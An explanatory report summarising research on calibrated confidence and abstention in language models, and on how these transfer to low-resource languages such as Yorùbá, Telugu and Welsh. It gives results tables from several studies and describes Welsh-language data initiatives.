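| Stated confidence | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.07 |
| 40% | 0.16 |
| 90% | −0.09 |

Training can give a model the highest average reward for reporting its true chance of being right, whatever that chance is. Ordinary software can then withhold every answer whose reported chance falls below a chosen threshold, so different users can have different thresholds without retraining the model.

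On a hard maths competition set, withholding doubtful answers raised the model's ratio of right to wrong answers by a factor of about 2.2, averaged over all thresholds. The same measure for GPT-5 was about 1.2. (The paper reports logarithms, and these factors assume natural ones.)

The comparison measures how well each model identifies its own errors, not which one is better at maths.

Wu and colleagues then tested the model on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, without further training. Its calibration error was similar to that of Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it answered far fewer questions correctly. This is evidence that a model can learn to state its confidence in one subject and use the skill in another. But a model that knows little can be well calibrated just by giving nearly every answer a low confidence score, as Llama 3 was in Yorùbá.

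### English training and confidence in Yorùbá

Most post-training uses text in well-resourced languages, and it can affect other languages in unintended ways. For *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, Huang, Lu and colleagues took three open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters and trained them to follow instructions. They then asked multiple-choice questions in 42 languages. These are the average results after training on one of the instruction sets, OpenHermes:

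| Model | Accuracy before and after | ECE before | ECE after | ECE after, with label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 32.6%, 37.2% | 5.1% | 31.7% | 4.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 35.4%, 37.2% | 4.1% | 5.3% | 4.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.1%, 43.9% | 2.3% | 7.1% | 3.2% |

Calibration worsened in all three models, most in the smallest. In Yorùbá, which does not appear in the instruction sets, confidence rose while accuracy stayed the same.

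Training normally sets a target of 100% for the right option and 0% for every other option, which pushes a model towards ever greater certainty. Label smoothing moves a small part of that probability to the other options. With four options and a smoothing rate of 0.1, the target becomes 92.5% for the right option and 2.5% for each of the others.

This removed most of the added error without any training text in the small languages, and average accuracy barely changed. It is therefore an easy precaution for a developer with no Yorùbá data. However, the main results concern calibration (whether confidence matches accuracy), not discrimination (whether confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones).

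Results were less consistent on a second, harder test in 29 languages. Mistral's expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 15.0% to about 13% after training, even without smoothing. Average accuracy also rose by 4 to 12 points across the three models, so instruction training can raise accuracy as well as confidence.

### Rewarding a model for judging itself

Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, trained models directly for faithful uncertainty. Yona is one of the co-authors. The training works as follows:

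1. The model writes several answers to a question, with a confidence score for every sentence.
2. Software compares each score with how consistently the model makes that claim across its answers. A score counts as faithful if the difference is small.
3. The model predicts how faithful its own scores are.
4. Each answer earns a reward for faithful scores, along with rewards for being correct, for confidence that matches accuracy, and for following the format.
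5. If an answer's scores are more faithful than average, the training gives that advantage extra weight when the prediction in step 3 was also good.

The extra weight is:

weight = 2 − (predicted share of faithful scores − actual share)²

If 80% of the scores were faithful, the weight is 1.99 when the model predicted 90% and 1.64 when it predicted 20%. The training therefore favours answers in which the model reported its confidence faithfully and accurately predicted that it had.

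A separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, then turned the numbers into hedges. A developer can change the style of the hedges without repeating the expensive training, which could help in languages where readers interpret a phrase such as "I think" differently. Someone would still have to find out what each hedge means to those readers.

The team trained Llama 3.1 8B and three sizes of Qwen3 on 2,000 questions from PopQA, the question set mentioned earlier. They tested the models on ten datasets, including PopQA, SimpleQA, school and college subjects, and maths. The table gives average results for numerical confidence in the trained models. Faithfulness runs from 0 to 1, and a lower Brier score means that internal confidence is closer to actual correctness:

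| Model | Faithfulness | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 0.60 | 31% | 0.33 |
| Llama, ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.77 | 40% | 0.20 |
| Llama, metacognitive feedback | 0.84 | 41% | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-8B, original | 0.54 | 55% | 0.31 |
| Qwen3-8B, ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.51 | 59% | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-8B, metacognitive feedback | 0.83 | 57% | 0.19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with a special prompt | 0.70 | 78% | 0.15 |
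| GPT-5, with a special prompt | 0.61 | 69% | 0.19 |

The small models became better than GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at expressing their own uncertainty, though they remained much less accurate. The gains extended to kinds of questions not used in training. Qwen3-8B's faithfulness rose from 0.57 to 0.86 on SimpleQA and from 0.59 to 0.83 on maths. Training on maths problems instead of PopQA worked almost as well, which suggests the models learned something more general than which PopQA subjects to doubt.

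Llama was more faithful with metacognitive feedback than with ordinary reinforcement learning, but its internal confidence was a worse guide to the truth, with a Brier score of 0.26 compared with 0.20 (lower is better). Liu and colleagues warn that faithful uncertainty does not replace checking an answer.

PopQA and SimpleQA contain obscure facts, so the results are relevant to the long tail. But none of the paper's tests focuses on a minority language or the law of a small place. A model could become more faithful on American trivia and still give a neighbouring state's income limit with full confidence.

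### Does learning to decline carry over to other languages?

Methods for getting a model to decline questions that work in English often work less well in other languages. In *Teaching LLMs to Abstain across Languages via Multilingual Feedback*, Feng, Shi and colleagues (2024) tested several such methods on GPT-4, ChatGPT and Aya-13B, a model built for many languages. They counted a decision as correct if the model declined a question it would have got wrong or answered one it would have got right.

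The low-resource languages were Bengali, Tamil, Nepali, Malayalam, Marathi, Telugu and Kannada. These are the shares of correct decisions on translated exam questions:

| Method | Aya, high-resource | Aya, low-resource | GPT-4, high-resource | GPT-4, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for a confidence score | 61.3% | 48.6% | 43.2% | 48.7% |
| Instruction tuning | 53.9% | 40.4% | 78.9% | 47.3% |
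| Feedback in English | 61.1% | 59.9% | 78.9% | 61.7% |
| Feedback in related languages | 63.1% | 63.5% | 78.5% | 67.8% |

Instruction tuning, which the team classes as a training method, lost 13.5 points with Aya and 31.6 with GPT-4. Asking Aya for its confidence failed because it gave almost every question in low-resource languages the same score, such as 0.8.

The methods in the last two rows use prompts instead of training. The model proposes an answer, writes three comments on whether it is correct, and then decides whether to keep it. Comments in three languages related to the user's own worked better than comments in English. They were most useful when they contradicted each other, a sign of doubt that comments in a single language might not have revealed.

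The measure can give too high a score to a model that declines too readily. A model that would get only 35% of questions right in a language would score 65% by declining them all, close to the best low-resource results in the table. The models are also old, and machine translation of the questions may have added errors. But the study gives good reason not to assume that a method tested in English will work for Telugu speakers.

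*Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages* (2025) found that a model's middle to upper-middle layers represent in similar ways across languages whether it knows an answer. Training on translated questions helped carry this signal from one language to another, so a developer may not need a full set of graded answers in every language. The study examined how models represent questions but did not show that they will decline the right ones in conversation.

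Luxembourgish suggests how far such transfer can go. It has little digital text, but it has close, well-resourced relatives, and most of its speakers use several languages. *Why Low-Resource NLP Needs More Than Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) therefore treats it as close to a best case for transfer, but still concludes that lasting good performance requires work in the language itself. The paper is about general language tasks, not about models declining to answer. Transfer would probably help less with a language that has no close relatives, such as Basque.

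### Does it carry over to other places?

A model that has learned to decline questions about some places' law may not decline questions about others'. Two studies found that models can decline unevenly across subjects, though neither trained them to decline. In Alrajeh's test, models rejected trick questions about the GDPR far more often than those about Saudi law. In Brzezinka's, Gemma-4-12B often declined questions about Polish people but rarely about Polish cities.

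A developer could test the transfer by training a model with threshold scoring on Medicaid questions from 40 states, then testing it on the other ten. The training would have failed if the model gave confident wrong answers about the new states, because it would have learned to hedge or decline on particular states rather than wherever its knowledge was weak. Declining every question about the new states would also be a failure, since it would show that the model had learned to avoid unfamiliar places.

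The training would count as successful only if the model answered some questions about the new states, and those answers were right more often than the ones it withheld. The developer should also report results for each state, since a good average could hide a state for which the model declined every question.

### Adding data instead

A developer can also reduce the need for a warning by improving the model where it is weak. On 11 September 2026 the Welsh Government announced that it would give data, resources and expertise to the British AI company Cosine to improve how its Lumen model handles Welsh (Stubbs, 2026, *Welsh Government partners with AI firm to advance Welsh-language AI*). Three months earlier, Cosine had signed up BT, HSBC, BAE and other companies to help build a British model called Lumen Sovereign (Constantin, 2026, *Cosine rallies UK giants to build a sovereign AI model*).

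*Wales is trying to teach AI to speak Welsh. Again* (Peters, 2026) reports that the Cosine agreement came two years after a similar one with OpenAI. The Cosine agreement is too recent to judge by its results. The Welsh Government's *Welsh language technology and artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026) lists what related projects produced in 2025–26. Bangor University collected nearly half a million English–Welsh sentence pairs and built language models that can reply in Welsh. The National Library of Wales created more than 1,000 Welsh Wikipedia articles about people in film and television.

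These figures measure how much data the projects added, not any gain in model accuracy. Because the sentence pairs are openly available, they could improve many models, but their openness also makes it harder to attribute a later improvement to one agreement.

Other evidence suggests that local data helps with both answers and warnings. Brzezinka found that the models adapted to Polish were better at recognising which Polish names they were likely to know. Yona and colleagues also see adding knowledge and expressing uncertainty as complementary, since more knowledge is the only remedy they offer for confident mistakes.

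Different kinds of training text improve a model in different ways. The UK-LLM project, a collaboration between University College London, Bangor University and the chipmaker NVIDIA, found too little Welsh text to train a model that reasons in Welsh. *UK unveils Sovereign AI collaboration designed for its languages and public services* describes how the team used other AI models to help create a large enough training set. Text made this way can improve a model's command of Welsh, but it is unlikely to add local facts that the other models lack.

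A model that writes excellent Welsh could still apply English tenancy law to a flat in Cardiff. Its fluency might even mislead more people by making the error more convincing. To correct the error, developers would need to include Welsh housing law, in English or Welsh, in the training data or the documents the model searches.

The Welsh projects funded for 2026–27 will report at the end of March 2027. To show the effect of new data, a developer could ask a model the same questions about Welsh law and public services before and after training, in Welsh and in English, and count right answers, confident errors and refusals separately. If the new data mainly improved the model's Welsh, its Welsh answers would catch up with its English ones, but both would still contain the same mistakes about Wales.
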